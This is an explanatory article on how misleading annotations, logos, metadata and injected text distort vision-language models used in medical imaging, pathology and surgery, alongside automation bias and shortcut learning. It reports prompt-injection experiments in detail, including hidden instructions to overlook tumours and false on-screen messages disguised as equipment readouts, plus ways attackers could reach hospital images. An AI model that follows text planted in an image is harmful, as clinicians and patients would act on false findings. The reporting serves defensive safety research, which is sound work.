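# Safety risks of vision-language models in clinical decision support: misleading annotations and automation bias

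## How does a vision-language model come to influence a medical decision?

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and produces text or, in some designs, a score for how well an image matches a piece of text. In medicine, the image may be an X-ray, a CT scan, a photograph of tissue on a glass slide or the video from an operation. The text may be a question, the reason for the examination or pages from the patient's record. When the output gives a clinician findings, probabilities or recommendations about a particular patient, the program counts as clinical decision support. The program can give a wrong answer because it misjudges what the image shows or because the image contains something that is not part of the patient, such as a pen note, a hospital logo or a scanner fault. The clinician may then accept that answer.

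*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses in imaging departments. A doctor can ask a question about an image ("Is there a fracture?"), search for similar past cases, or have the software triage the waiting list so that urgent scans come first. The use that has drawn most attention is report drafting, where the model writes a report that the radiologist corrects and signs. Harrison.Rad 1.5, a radiology model, drafts from the images, earlier examinations and the clinical context, according to its maker's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). In the operating room, a model could monitor the video and warn of bleeding or a forgotten sponge. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models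 on these two tasks, among others.

Much of this has yet to happen. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, a review from June 2026, describes the models as not yet widely used in healthcare. As of December 2024, no such model held a medical-device licence, according to Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues in *A pen mark is all you need*. But more and more patients are already uploading their own X-rays and MRI scans to general chatbots, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

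### How the image and the text come together

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into lists of numbers. It writes by predicting each token from the ones before it. To give it a picture, developers have to turn the picture into lists of numbers of the same kind. The usual method goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), in which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut images into small square patches and fed them in sequence to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformer processed the patches much as it would a sentence, and classified the images very well.

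In a vision-language model this part is the image encoder. A second, smaller component (often called a projector) converts the encoder's output into visual tokens that the language model can use. The program then joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the text prompt. If the visual tokens are *v*₁ … *v*ₘ and the text tokens are *t*₁ … *t*ₙ, the model draws the *k*-th token of its answer from the probability distribution

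P(*y*ₖ | *v*₁ … *v*ₘ, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ, *y*₁ … *y*ₖ₋₁).

Every word of the answer can thus depend on the image, on the question, on the record and on the words already written.

Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the input sizes for a small open medical model. The software rescales each image to 896 × 896 pixels and represents it with 256 visual tokens, so each token stands for about 3,100 pixels on average. A CT scan is a stack of slices. The model takes at most 85 slices (21,760 tokens), so the software picks slices at even intervals from larger stacks. A tissue slide is far too large to use whole, so the software randomly chooses up to 126 patches (32,256 tokens) from the areas that contain tissue. The referring doctor's reason for a scan goes into the prompt as ordinary text.

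These engineering choices are meant to save memory, but they also determine what can affect the answer. If the software skips a slice, a lesion in that slice cannot affect the answer. MedGemma's patches would probably leave out a note on bare glass beside the tissue, but a screenshot of the whole slide would include it.

Writing that does get into the image is processed the same way as the tissue. The encoder turns the pixels of both into visual tokens, and nothing in the formula above separates the two or identifies who wrote the text. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied how single letters and digits activate the attention heads of an open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Attention heads are the units inside a language model that carry information from one position in the sequence to another. Characters of similar shape activated many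 of the same heads. For example, "1" and "i" had four of their top five in common. The researchers attribute this to similar shapes leaving the image encoder as similar representations, which then trigger the same heads in the language model.

*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) adds that, in two generations of Qwen models, the heads that transcribe writing in images overlap with the heads that find and copy passages of ordinary text. This suggests that, after the encoder, the model processes a pen note much as it processes a sentence in the prompt. Neither work examined the closed commercial models, so the details of the finding may not hold for them.

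### How well the models read clean images

The answer depends heavily on the model and the task, and two results from the summer of 2026 show how widely the figures can vary. In the first, Mizuho Nishio of Kobe University and colleagues gave six models 247 chest X-rays, 154 of which contained a single lung nodule confirmed by CT. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports that sensitivity, the share of real nodules that a model reported, ranged from 0.6% (1 of 154) to 27.3% (42 of 154). Specificity, the share of nodule-free images on which a model correctly reported none, was much better, at 71% to 100%. The highest overall accuracy was 44.5%, below the 62% that a model would have scored by answering "nodule" every time.

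The models did poorly, but the test was narrow. The models were small or old by the standards of 2026 (GPT-4o-mini was among them). Five of them received only a general request for a concise report and the sixth received no prompt, so the test measured what a model mentions without being asked. The study also had no human readers for comparison. The preprint, *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, notes that the models did best on obvious nodules. The result doesn't apply to older, single-purpose software. Diagnostic Imaging reported on a comparison in which one dedicated program found 89% of nodules and radiologists found 71%.

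*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by five medical models with the hospital radiologists' original reports, using chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists graded the reports without knowing which were which. They found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 13.9% of gradings of the hospital radiologists' reports, compared with 5.3% for AIRead, a commercial model, and 16.8% to 43.0% for the other four models. AIRead also reported 36.6% of the nodules and masses visible on same-day CT, while the hospital's radiologists reported 20.5%, but it raised more false alarms (its specificity was 87.4%, theirs 97.0%).

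The radiologists' 20.5% makes the Kobe figures easier to interpret, because many nodules that CT reveals are very hard for anyone to see on a plain X-ray. The comparison with doctors needs some caution because all the patients came from one hospital, a national doctors' strike had raised the workload there for part of the period, and AIRead's maker is among the authors' affiliations. Still, AIRead did better than both residents and board-certified radiologists when the researchers looked at each group separately.

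General-purpose models have improved fast. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built a test of difficult cases called Radiology's Last Exam, on which radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. In September 2025 the best model scored about 30%. Two months later Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51%, the lab reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The 2026 version has 200 cases and deducts points for confident mistakes but not for answering "I don't know". Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The leading models came close to the radiologists in the share of cases they got right, The Decoder reports. The open-weight models and those built for medicine did worse, often giving wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

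A high detection rate can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) asked nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a polyp?". The models found 83% to 89% of real lesions. When Gurram digitally erased the lesions and asked again, the models still reported 41% to 62% of them. Some of those answers may be reasonable, because physicians who checked the erased images also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings. But in colonoscopy images, where the physicians' readings mostly indicated that the polyps were gone, the models still reported 45% of them.

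*ABRA* (2026), a test of general models that operate radiology software by themselves, isolates the same weakness. Models marked findings correctly in 84% to 100% of tasks when they were given the findings, but succeeded in only 0% to 25% when they had to find the lesions themselves. Zhang and colleagues tested four somewhat older models on surgical video, and these answered 65% to 80% of questions correctly. They were strong on bleeding (80% to 100%) and weaker on judging a surgeon's skill.

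A clinician who uses one of the better models will therefore see that it is right about most common findings, and has some reason to rely on it. That reliance becomes a problem when it extends to cases where the model is wrong.

### Terms for what goes wrong

An annotation is any mark or writing a person or device adds to a medical image. It is a misleading label if it states or implies a finding the image does not show. The other terms concern the model's input or the clinician's response to its output. The examples are invented.

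| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | A distortion that arises when a device acquires or processes an image | A patient moves during an MRI scan, and the blur looks like a lesion. |
| Shortcut | A feature that predicts the right answer in the training or test data but is not medical evidence for it | A model links the "portable" stamp on bedside X-rays with pneumonia, because very sick patients have their X-rays taken in bed. |
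| Prompt injection | Text or imagery in the input that acts as an instruction or claim and changes the output against the user's intent | An intruder adds "no bleeding" to a surgical video, and the model stops reporting a bleed. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept automated output and to discount evidence against it | A doctor signs a draft report that does not fit the patient's symptoms. |
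| Commission error | Following a wrong automated finding; in the strictest measure, giving up a correct judgement for it | A radiologist calls an X-ray normal, then changes the report after the model wrongly names a fracture. |
| Omission error | Missing something because the automated system did not flag it | A radiologist passes over a small nodule on an image that the software left unmarked. |
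| Anchoring | Giving too much weight to the first value or opinion seen | A doctor who first sees "90% likely pneumonia" settles on 80%, where the X-ray alone would have suggested 40%. |

Prompt injection can happen by accident, when a pathologist's routine pen note has the same effect as a deliberate attack. Clusmann and colleagues call this incidental prompt injection.

### One slide, from the pen to the treatment

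Pathologists often write a fraction on the glass slide, giving the number of lymph nodes that contain tumour over the number of nodes on the slide. Suppose a surgeon has removed a colon cancer along with twelve nearby lymph nodes. A trainee looks through the nodes, sees no tumour and writes "0/12", but one node contains a deposit 2 millimetres across. The note is a misleading label. The error is easiest to stop at this point, if a colleague checks the count against the tissue or the laboratory wipes the glass before scanning.

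The laboratory scans the slide with the note still on it. The hospital's program then sends the model an overview of the whole slide with the question "How many lymph nodes contain tumour?" Software that kept only the tissue areas might have removed the ink. A glass slide is about 75 millimetres long, so at MedGemma's resolution each visual token would cover nearly 5 millimetres, more than twice the width of the deposit, while the note's digits are large and dark. The question also asks for a count, which the note already supplies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists counting objects in an image among the simple tasks that leading general models still struggle with.

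The model classifies all twelve nodes as free of tumour, much as the three models in Clusmann's experiment repeated false labels. The software could still catch the mistake by covering the writing, running the query again and alerting the pathologist if the two answers differ. It could also send close-up views of each node, so that many more tokens represent the deposit.

The senior pathologist opens the case and sees that the note and the model's answer agree. The model's answer is a copy of the note, though the two look like separate opinions. If the pathologist has already noticed the deposit and now dismisses it as harmless cells, that is a commission error in the strict sense. If the pathologist skims the node because nothing has drawn attention to it, that is an omission error. Anchoring may contribute to either error, since "0/12" was the first thing on the screen. The safeguard at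 this point is for the pathologist to examine the tissue and record a judgement before the software reveals the model's answer, so that any disagreement is visible.

The signed report states that the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes. Oncologists usually offer chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery when the nodes contain tumour, but many patients with clear nodes have only regular check-ups. This patient goes home without chemotherapy. The error could still have been caught at the meeting where the surgeon, oncologist and pathologist agree on the treatment, but only if someone had put the slide itself back on the screen. After that meeting everyone works from the written report, and nobody has much reason to look at the slide again unless the cancer returns.

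## What does a model do when writing on an image contradicts what the image shows?

Pen notes such as "0/12" are common on pathology slides. Clusmann and colleagues looked through 3,795 slides from nine collections in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive for cancer research, and found pen marks on an average of 11.6% of them. The share ranged from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. It is probably higher in hospital archives, because contributors to TCGA may have wiped or cropped their slides before uploading them.

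Five German pathology institutes then each checked at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the previous five years. On average, 18.1% of their slides had pen marks, and 30.1% of cases included at least one marked slide. Of the marked slides, 66.6% had readable text and 44.7% had an outlined area of tissue (some had both), so about one slide in eight had words or numbers on it.

Much of this writing is harmless, such as the case numbers and hospital names in the public archive. But the writing there also included tumour sizes and counts of lymph nodes with and without tumour, which someone might ask a model about. The survey did not record how many of the notes were wrong, so it's hard to say how often a pen note would mislead a model in practice.

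### Three versions of the same slide

The researchers tested how such notes affect three general-purpose models from 2024, using four questions. The models' scores on slides without writing were mediocre, with one exception.

| Question | Slides | Possible answers | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How deeply has the tumour grown (its T stage)? | 14, colorectal cancer | 5 | 38% | 50% | 68% |
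| How many lymph nodes contain tumour? | 13, breast cancer | up to 20 | 31% | 36% | 23% |
| Which gene has mutated: BRAF, RAS or neither? | 15, thyroid cancer | 3 | 60% | 93% | 38% |
| Which organ does the tumour come from? | 30, prostate and ovarian cancer | 5 | 30% | 43% | 18% |

For the first three questions, the researchers made three versions of every image: one without writing, one with a correct handwritten label and one with a false label. They placed the label on the emptiest part of the image. A false T stage or node count was always at least two steps away from the truth. They showed each model every version three times, which gave 1,134 answers for the 42 slides.

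When the image carried a label, all three models stopped answering from the tissue and copied the label. Their accuracy fell to 0% when the label was false, and rose to 100% for both Claude models and 84% for GPT-4o when it was correct.

The thyroid slides are the strongest evidence that false labels can mislead a model, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet could read the slides without them. It got 93% right without a label and 0% with a false one. Claude 3 Opus's score of 60% on the same slides is less informative, because nine of the 15 tumours had a BRAF mutation and a model that always answered "BRAF" would have scored the same.

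For the question about the organ, the researchers invented two institutions, a prostate cancer centre and an ovarian cancer centre, and put one of their logos in the corner of each slide. Although a logo isn't a statement about the patient, the models named the right organ in 90% to 100% of answers when the logo matched the tumour and in 0% to 9% when it didn't. The logos also made the models much less likely to suggest breast, lung or bowel cancer, which neither logo mentioned.

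The models rarely flagged a problem, even though the researchers had asked them to flag any input that looked suspicious or contradictory. They flagged falsely labelled slides significantly more often than unlabelled ones only on the thyroid question. On the other two questions with handwritten labels, the flags showed no clear pattern.

The researchers then repeated all the queries, which doubled the number of answers from 1,944 to 3,888. This time they told the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks, which could be misleading. The instruction made no significant difference overall. On images with false writing, accuracy went from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed at 0% for GPT-4o.

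GPT-4o's accuracy on correctly labelled images rose from 91% to 100% after it was told to disregard the labels. If it had done so, its accuracy should have fallen towards its much lower scores on unlabelled slides. Mentioning the labels may have made the model rely on them more, but the experiment can't show whether it did. The researchers also tried only one wording, so a better instruction may exist.

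### Is it wrong to copy the label?

A pathologist's note usually comes from someone who has examined the tissue properly. Clusmann and colleagues acknowledge that such notes are more often right than wrong, and that it is plausible for a model to use them. Doctors also rely on context. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists judged 99 skin specimens, all moles or melanomas. The panel agreed completely on 36 specimens when it had only the tissue and on 51 when it also had clinical information. Greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, but few pathologists would want to work without knowing the patient's age or the lesion's location.

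A little arithmetic shows when copying is the better bet. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. The model's own reading of the tissue is right with probability *a*, the note is right with probability *r*, and the two make their mistakes independently. If they disagree, the probability that the tissue reading is the correct one is

*a*(1 − *r*) / [*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*].

This is below one half whenever *r* is greater than *a*, so a model that has to give one answer should go with whichever source is more reliable. Suppose notes are right 98% of the time (an invented figure). A model that reads tissue with 60% accuracy should then nearly always defer to the note, since its own reading would be correct in only 3% of disagreements. A model with 93% accuracy should still defer, but its reading would be correct in 21% of disagreements, often enough that it should mention the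 conflict.

This is why the models' failure to flag the contradiction matters more than their wrong answers. A model that copied the label but added that the tissue looked different would have been useful to a pathologist. The models' reliance on the label when told to judge the tissue alone is also hard to excuse. Labels may well be good evidence, but a user who gives that instruction has a reason for it.

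Copying also defeats the purpose of a second opinion, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this. If 20 of 1,000 slides have wrong notes, a model that copies every note scores 98% and catches none of the errors. A model that reads only the tissue, with 93% accuracy, scores lower but would disagree with about 19 of the 20 wrong notes, along with about 69 of the 980 correct ones. A laboratory that already has the notes gains nothing from the first model. It could find most of its errors by re-examining the roughly 88 slides where the second model disagrees with the notes.

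A logo can be weak evidence of which organ a slide shows, since a specialist centre for prostate cancer treats mostly prostate cancer. GPT-4o had little other information to use, as it scored 18% without a logo, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five organs. The Claude models had more to use on the prostate slides, where both identified 58% correctly without a logo, but they still mostly answered according to the logo when one was present.

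### Newer models and specialist models

All three models in this experiment were replaced long ago. In the closest repeat on newer models, published in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their public web pages in April 2026. They asked the models to classify the lesions in 52 close-up skin photographs as benign or malignant. Half were harmless moles and half were invasive melanomas, all confirmed under the microscope. In the altered versions, the researchers added one word contradicting the correct diagnosis to a corner of the picture, to the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the image), or to both.

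Without the word, the models were right in 58% to 62% of their answers, only a little better than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. With the word, accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.9%, and it made almost no difference whether the word was in the picture or the metadata. The metadata result is more troubling for practice because a doctor looking at the photograph would not see the word. The researchers could not see how the companies' software handles the files, so they don't know how the word reached the models.

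Two common ways of checking a model's answer, asking again and asking for a confidence score, also failed. When asked three times about the unaltered photographs, the models contradicted themselves in 15% to 25% of cases, but with the misleading word added, they repeated the same answer in at least 98% of cases. Adding the word did not lower any model's average confidence score, and it raised GPT-5.4's by about six points out of 100.

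Models two years newer were about as easy to mislead as those in the pen-mark study, but the dermatology test has some gaps. The arithmetic of unequal sources applies here too. The models' own readings were so poor that they would do better to follow any label that is more than about 60% reliable. The prompt required answers in nine fixed fields, with none for a warning, so the models had no obvious place to report a conflict. The researchers also didn't test a correct word or a neutral one. Without a correct word for comparison, we can't tell whether the confidence scores were lower when word and lesion disagreed than when they agreed. Güler and colleagues call the design a worst case because it assumes someone who knows the diagnosis and writes the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also belong to an earlier generation than the Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra that Gurram tested.

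The pen-mark study covered only general commercial models, so it doesn't show whether a model built for medicine would do better. EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre that co-led the study, suggests in its announcement *Potential weakness of popular AI models* that models trained for pathology would presumably make fewer such errors. The team had not tested this, and the evidence from elsewhere is not encouraging.

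*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested SlideChat, a pathology model that answers questions about whole slides, on 1,227 multiple-choice questions from a standard test. SlideChat answered 74.82% correctly with the slides and 74.41% without them, so it gained almost nothing from seeing the tissue. The language model it was built on scored 43.52% without slides, so SlideChat must have learned during its medical training which answers tend to be right. A second pathology model, WSI-LLaVA, scored a few percentage points lower without the slides. The test involved no misleading labels, but a model that barely uses the slide is unlikely to notice when a label contradicts it.

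Misleading text has affected specialist models directly, too. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a test of WhyLesionCLIP, a model for recognising skin lesions, in which added text reduced the accuracy of melanoma detection by up to 22%. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, studied three image encoders, two medical and one general, which hospitals could use to look up similar past cases. They measured how far misleading text on a skin photograph shifted the encoder's output towards the meaning of the words, relative to unrelated phrases. The shift was 0.37 and 0.33 for the two medical encoders and 0.27 for the general one, so medical training had not made the encoders any less susceptible. (Three encoders are too few to conclude that it makes them more so.)

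Paul and colleagues also included the control that the dermatology test lacked. For one of the medical encoders, they replaced the misleading text with neutral text of the same length, position and contrast, and the shift was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. So the meaning of the words mattered, and the presence of something extra on the photograph could not explain the effect alone. The text also had to be large enough for the encoder to read. When the software shrank the whole photograph before the search, the same misleading text had much less influence on which past cases came up.

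### Text that someone adds on purpose

Most of the misleading text in these experiments imitated something that staff could leave on an image by accident. Two other studies tested deliberate attacks. The first, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), used CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and photographic images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers. In 594 queries to four models, the researchers hid instructions to overlook the tumour, placing them in the text of the query, in the image or in an earlier image.

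All four models missed many more tumours as a result. The share of tumours missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Text that a person would hardly notice worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus, for example, missed 14% of tumours when the text was faint, compared with 69% when it was conspicuous.

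The three Claude and GPT models that copied every false pen label resisted some of the hidden instructions. The most likely reason is that text influences a model less when the image gives it strong evidence, and these cancers were obvious, whereas the pathology questions were hard. But this is only a guess, because the two studies differed in many other ways, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the thyroid slides count against it.

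The researchers also tried two defences: a reminder to behave ethically, and a second copy of the model that checked the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. Neither helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the reminder reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. In the pen-mark study, instructing the same model to look only at the tissue had no such effect. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise an order to deny an obvious tumour as suspicious, while handwritten notes are normal on slides. The ethical reminder was also relevant to an attempt at deception, whereas none of the possible answers about the pathology slides was unethical. If this explanation is right, ordinary notes will be harder to defend against than crude attacks.

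In the second study, Zhang and colleagues tested how models respond to false claims about surgical video, using 100 short clips and eight tasks. The models had to spot a gauze sponge, a needle, a specimen bag, a polyp or bleeding, recognise the stage of an operation, rate the surgeon's handling of tissue, and judge whether the surgeon had exposed the right structures before cutting during a gallbladder removal. The researchers gave each model six versions of each clip: one unaltered, one with a false statement in the text of the question, and four with a false status message on the video for different lengths of time.

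| Model | Unaltered | False text in question | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |

The longer the message stayed on the screen, the more answers it changed. A typical 30-second clip had 750 frames, and even a message on only the last frame lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's score from 65% to 39%. A surgeon watching the screen would see that frame for a twenty-fifth of a second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant of the four models, and its output sometimes included a warning that the text on the video did not fit the scene. Its score still fell by 30 percentage points when the message stayed on screen for the whole clip.

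The researchers looked at bleeding more closely, using ten clips that showed it and ten that didn't. Text falsely saying there was no bleeding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection of bleeding from 100% to 77%, and text falsely reporting bleeding reduced its accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 90% to 67%. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%, so it reported bleeding in nearly every case. A surgeon who gets repeated false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

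The surgical team might notice a crude message on the video, so the researchers also disguised it as one of the equipment readouts that normally appear on the screen. GPT-o4-mini-high recognised 80% of the bleeds with no message and 50% with either the conspicuous or the disguised one. The other three models did better with the disguised message. Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognised 93% and Qwen 2.5-VL 58%. With ten clips per condition, small differences between these figures don't mean much.

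In a last experiment, the models had to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. The false message made these descriptions less accurate too, so a careful reader could not count on a contradiction between description and verdict to reveal the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro described all four features correctly in the unaltered clips, but with the message on the screen it was right only 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the feature. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on quantity fell from 73% to 33%. Descriptions of flow and quantity suffered most, while those of colour stayed fairly accurate. Describing the scene first did not reliably protect the verdict. With the message on the screen, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's verdict accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

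Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts the model's perception of the scene at an early stage. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the false message determined the answer first and the model then wrote a description to match. This is possible because a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. The difference hardly matters to a clinician reading the output, because in either case the supporting details agree with the wrong answer and make it look better founded than it is.

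In the dermatology test, by contrast, the misleading word hardly changed the models' other answers. Their average accuracy on seven other items, such as the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, was 45.9% without the word and 44.3% with it. Most of those items have no direct bearing on whether the lesion is cancer. Only accuracy on the lesion's size changed significantly, falling from 60.5% to 53.2%, and doctors consider size when they suspect melanoma. The two studies suggest that misleading text distorts the findings related to its claim but not the others, so an otherwise accurate description is no evidence that the diagnosis is sound.

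### Accidents and attacks compared

Accidental injection is currently much more likely than a deliberate attack. A laboratory that scans 100,000 slides a year and marks them as often as the German institutes do would have about 12,000 slides with readable text. If one in ten of those notes stated a finding and one in a hundred of those findings were wrong (both rates are invented), the laboratory would produce 12 misleading labels a year. In other specialties, the sources that Güler and colleagues mention are diagnostic text left on screenshots from teaching files, labels that hospital systems add when they export an image, and file names carried over from old reports. Zhang and colleagues concede that there is little evidence about how often attacks happen.

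Someone doing their normal work can add a misleading note to an image by accident. An attacker has to change the input before it reaches the model, but doesn't need access to the model itself. In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues describe several weak points. Patients often bring scans from outside practices on unprotected discs, and a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor sends to a chatbot. In the operating room, the weak point is the connection between the camera equipment and the computer that runs the model, especially if that computer belongs to a cloud provider. Possible attackers include blackmailers, disgruntled employees and hostile states.

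Many intruders in a hospital's systems would probably falsify the report or lock the files and demand a ransom instead of using prompt injection. That technique adds most to the danger when an outsider can reach the images but not the records, as with a disc from another clinic, or when the attacker wants the error to look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

The harm also differs. When a pathologist writes a wrong note, the mistake exists before a model processes the slide, and the model then falsely confirms it, as with the "0/12" slide. A correct mark can also do harm if the model applies it to the wrong question. For instance, a genuine hospital logo could suggest the wrong organ for a patient with an unusual tumour. These errors would usually affect one patient at a time, although a logo that a scanner stamps on every slide could affect many.

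A deliberate attack introduces a new error, and the attacker can choose the most damaging one, such as hiding every cancer in a batch of scans. The attack can also leave clinicians little time to react. A pathologist who doubts a model's answer can still check the slide, but a missed bleed during surgery can become dangerous within minutes.

The two kinds of text also differ in who can catch them. A pathologist can read a pen note, recognise a colleague's handwriting and decide how much to rely on it. Nobody in the room can do that with a word hidden in a file's metadata, and few would think to question a message that looks like a gas-pressure reading. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not consider a surgical team watching the screen a sufficient safeguard, and want software to check the video for added text before the model receives it.

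## Can rulers, arrows and other routine marks give a model the wrong answer?

A ruler beside a mole can affect a model's diagnosis. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so a collection of skin photographs may contain more rulers beside cancers than beside harmless moles. A model trained on these photographs may learn the shortcut of treating a ruler as a sign of cancer. Arrows and circles in test questions raise a different problem because they can show a model where to look. Other marks, such as the letter that distinguishes left from right on an X-ray, carry information that a model should use.

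### How a model learns to detect rulers

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier, a model that sorts images into fixed categories, on 500 photographs of malignant skin lesions and 500 of benign ones. A ruler appears in 450 of the malignant photographs and 50 of the benign ones. The training software runs a photograph through the classifier, compares the output with the correct label and adjusts the classifier slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

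A ruler has straight edges and evenly spaced lines, and looks much the same in every photograph, while the signs of melanoma are subtle and vary from patient to patient. Adjustments that help the network detect rulers therefore reduce the error quickly. A classifier that answers "malignant" whenever it detects a ruler is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs, and only the other 100 still contribute much to its learning about skin.

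The hospital then tests the classifier on new photographs from the same clinic, where the rulers follow the same pattern, and it again scores about 90%. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that this differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised details of its training images and does badly on any new ones, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut does badly only when the pattern changes, as in the last three rows of this invented table.

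| Source of the photographs | Malignant, with / without ruler | Benign, with / without ruler | Accuracy of "ruler means malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic that supplied the training data | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 90% |
| A clinic that measures every lesion | 500 / 0 | 500 / 0 | 50%, with a false alarm for every harmless mole |
| Patients at home, without rulers | 0 / 500 | 0 / 500 | 50%, with every cancer missed |
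| A clinic that measures the moles it is monitoring and removes suspicious ones at once | 50 / 450 | 450 / 50 | 10% |

A real classifier would probably combine the ruler with what it has learned about skin. If the two kinds of evidence are independent for a given diagnosis, the best prediction on the training data is

odds of cancer = odds from the skin alone × P(ruler | malignant) / P(ruler | benign).

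The last factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9 when the photograph includes a ruler and 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, when it doesn't. If a mole's appearance alone suggests a 20% chance of cancer (odds of 1 to 4), a ruler beside it raises the estimate to 69%, and the absence of one lowers it to 3%. At the clinic that measures every lesion, the ruler is not evidence about the diagnosis and the right answer is 20%, but the trained model still multiplies the odds by nine and gives 69%.

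### Hospital tokens, ink, drains and calipers

Zech and colleagues produced a real version of this table using chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained networks to detect pneumonia in samples of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every sample, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each system. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

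When pneumonia was equally common among Mount Sinai and NIH patients, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.732 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two systems and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap is large.

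The network could gain from the imbalance only by telling the hospitals apart, which was easy. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two systems. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because its appearance varied by hospital. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

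That experiment changed the mix of patients but not the images. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested the mark itself, using photographs of the same 130 lesions with and without violet surgical ink. The researchers ran both sets through a network approved as a medical device in Europe. With ink, the network's false alarms rose from 17 to 58 of the 107 harmless moles, reducing its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. It detected all 23 melanomas with ink and 22 without.

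The researchers then cropped the marked photographs to the lesion, and the false alarms fell to three, fewer than on the unmarked photographs. Other things around the lesions may therefore have caused false alarms too, although cropping probably also made the lesions larger in the network's input. The researchers suspect that ink was more common on melanomas than on other lesions in the network's 120,000 training images.

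Evidence on chest drains is more extensive but less direct. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a tube to drain air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the mistakes of a network trained on NIH X-rays. Many of the cases it had missed showed no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test images and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a difference hidden by the overall AUC of 0.87. The patients without drains were the untreated ones, who were in the most danger.

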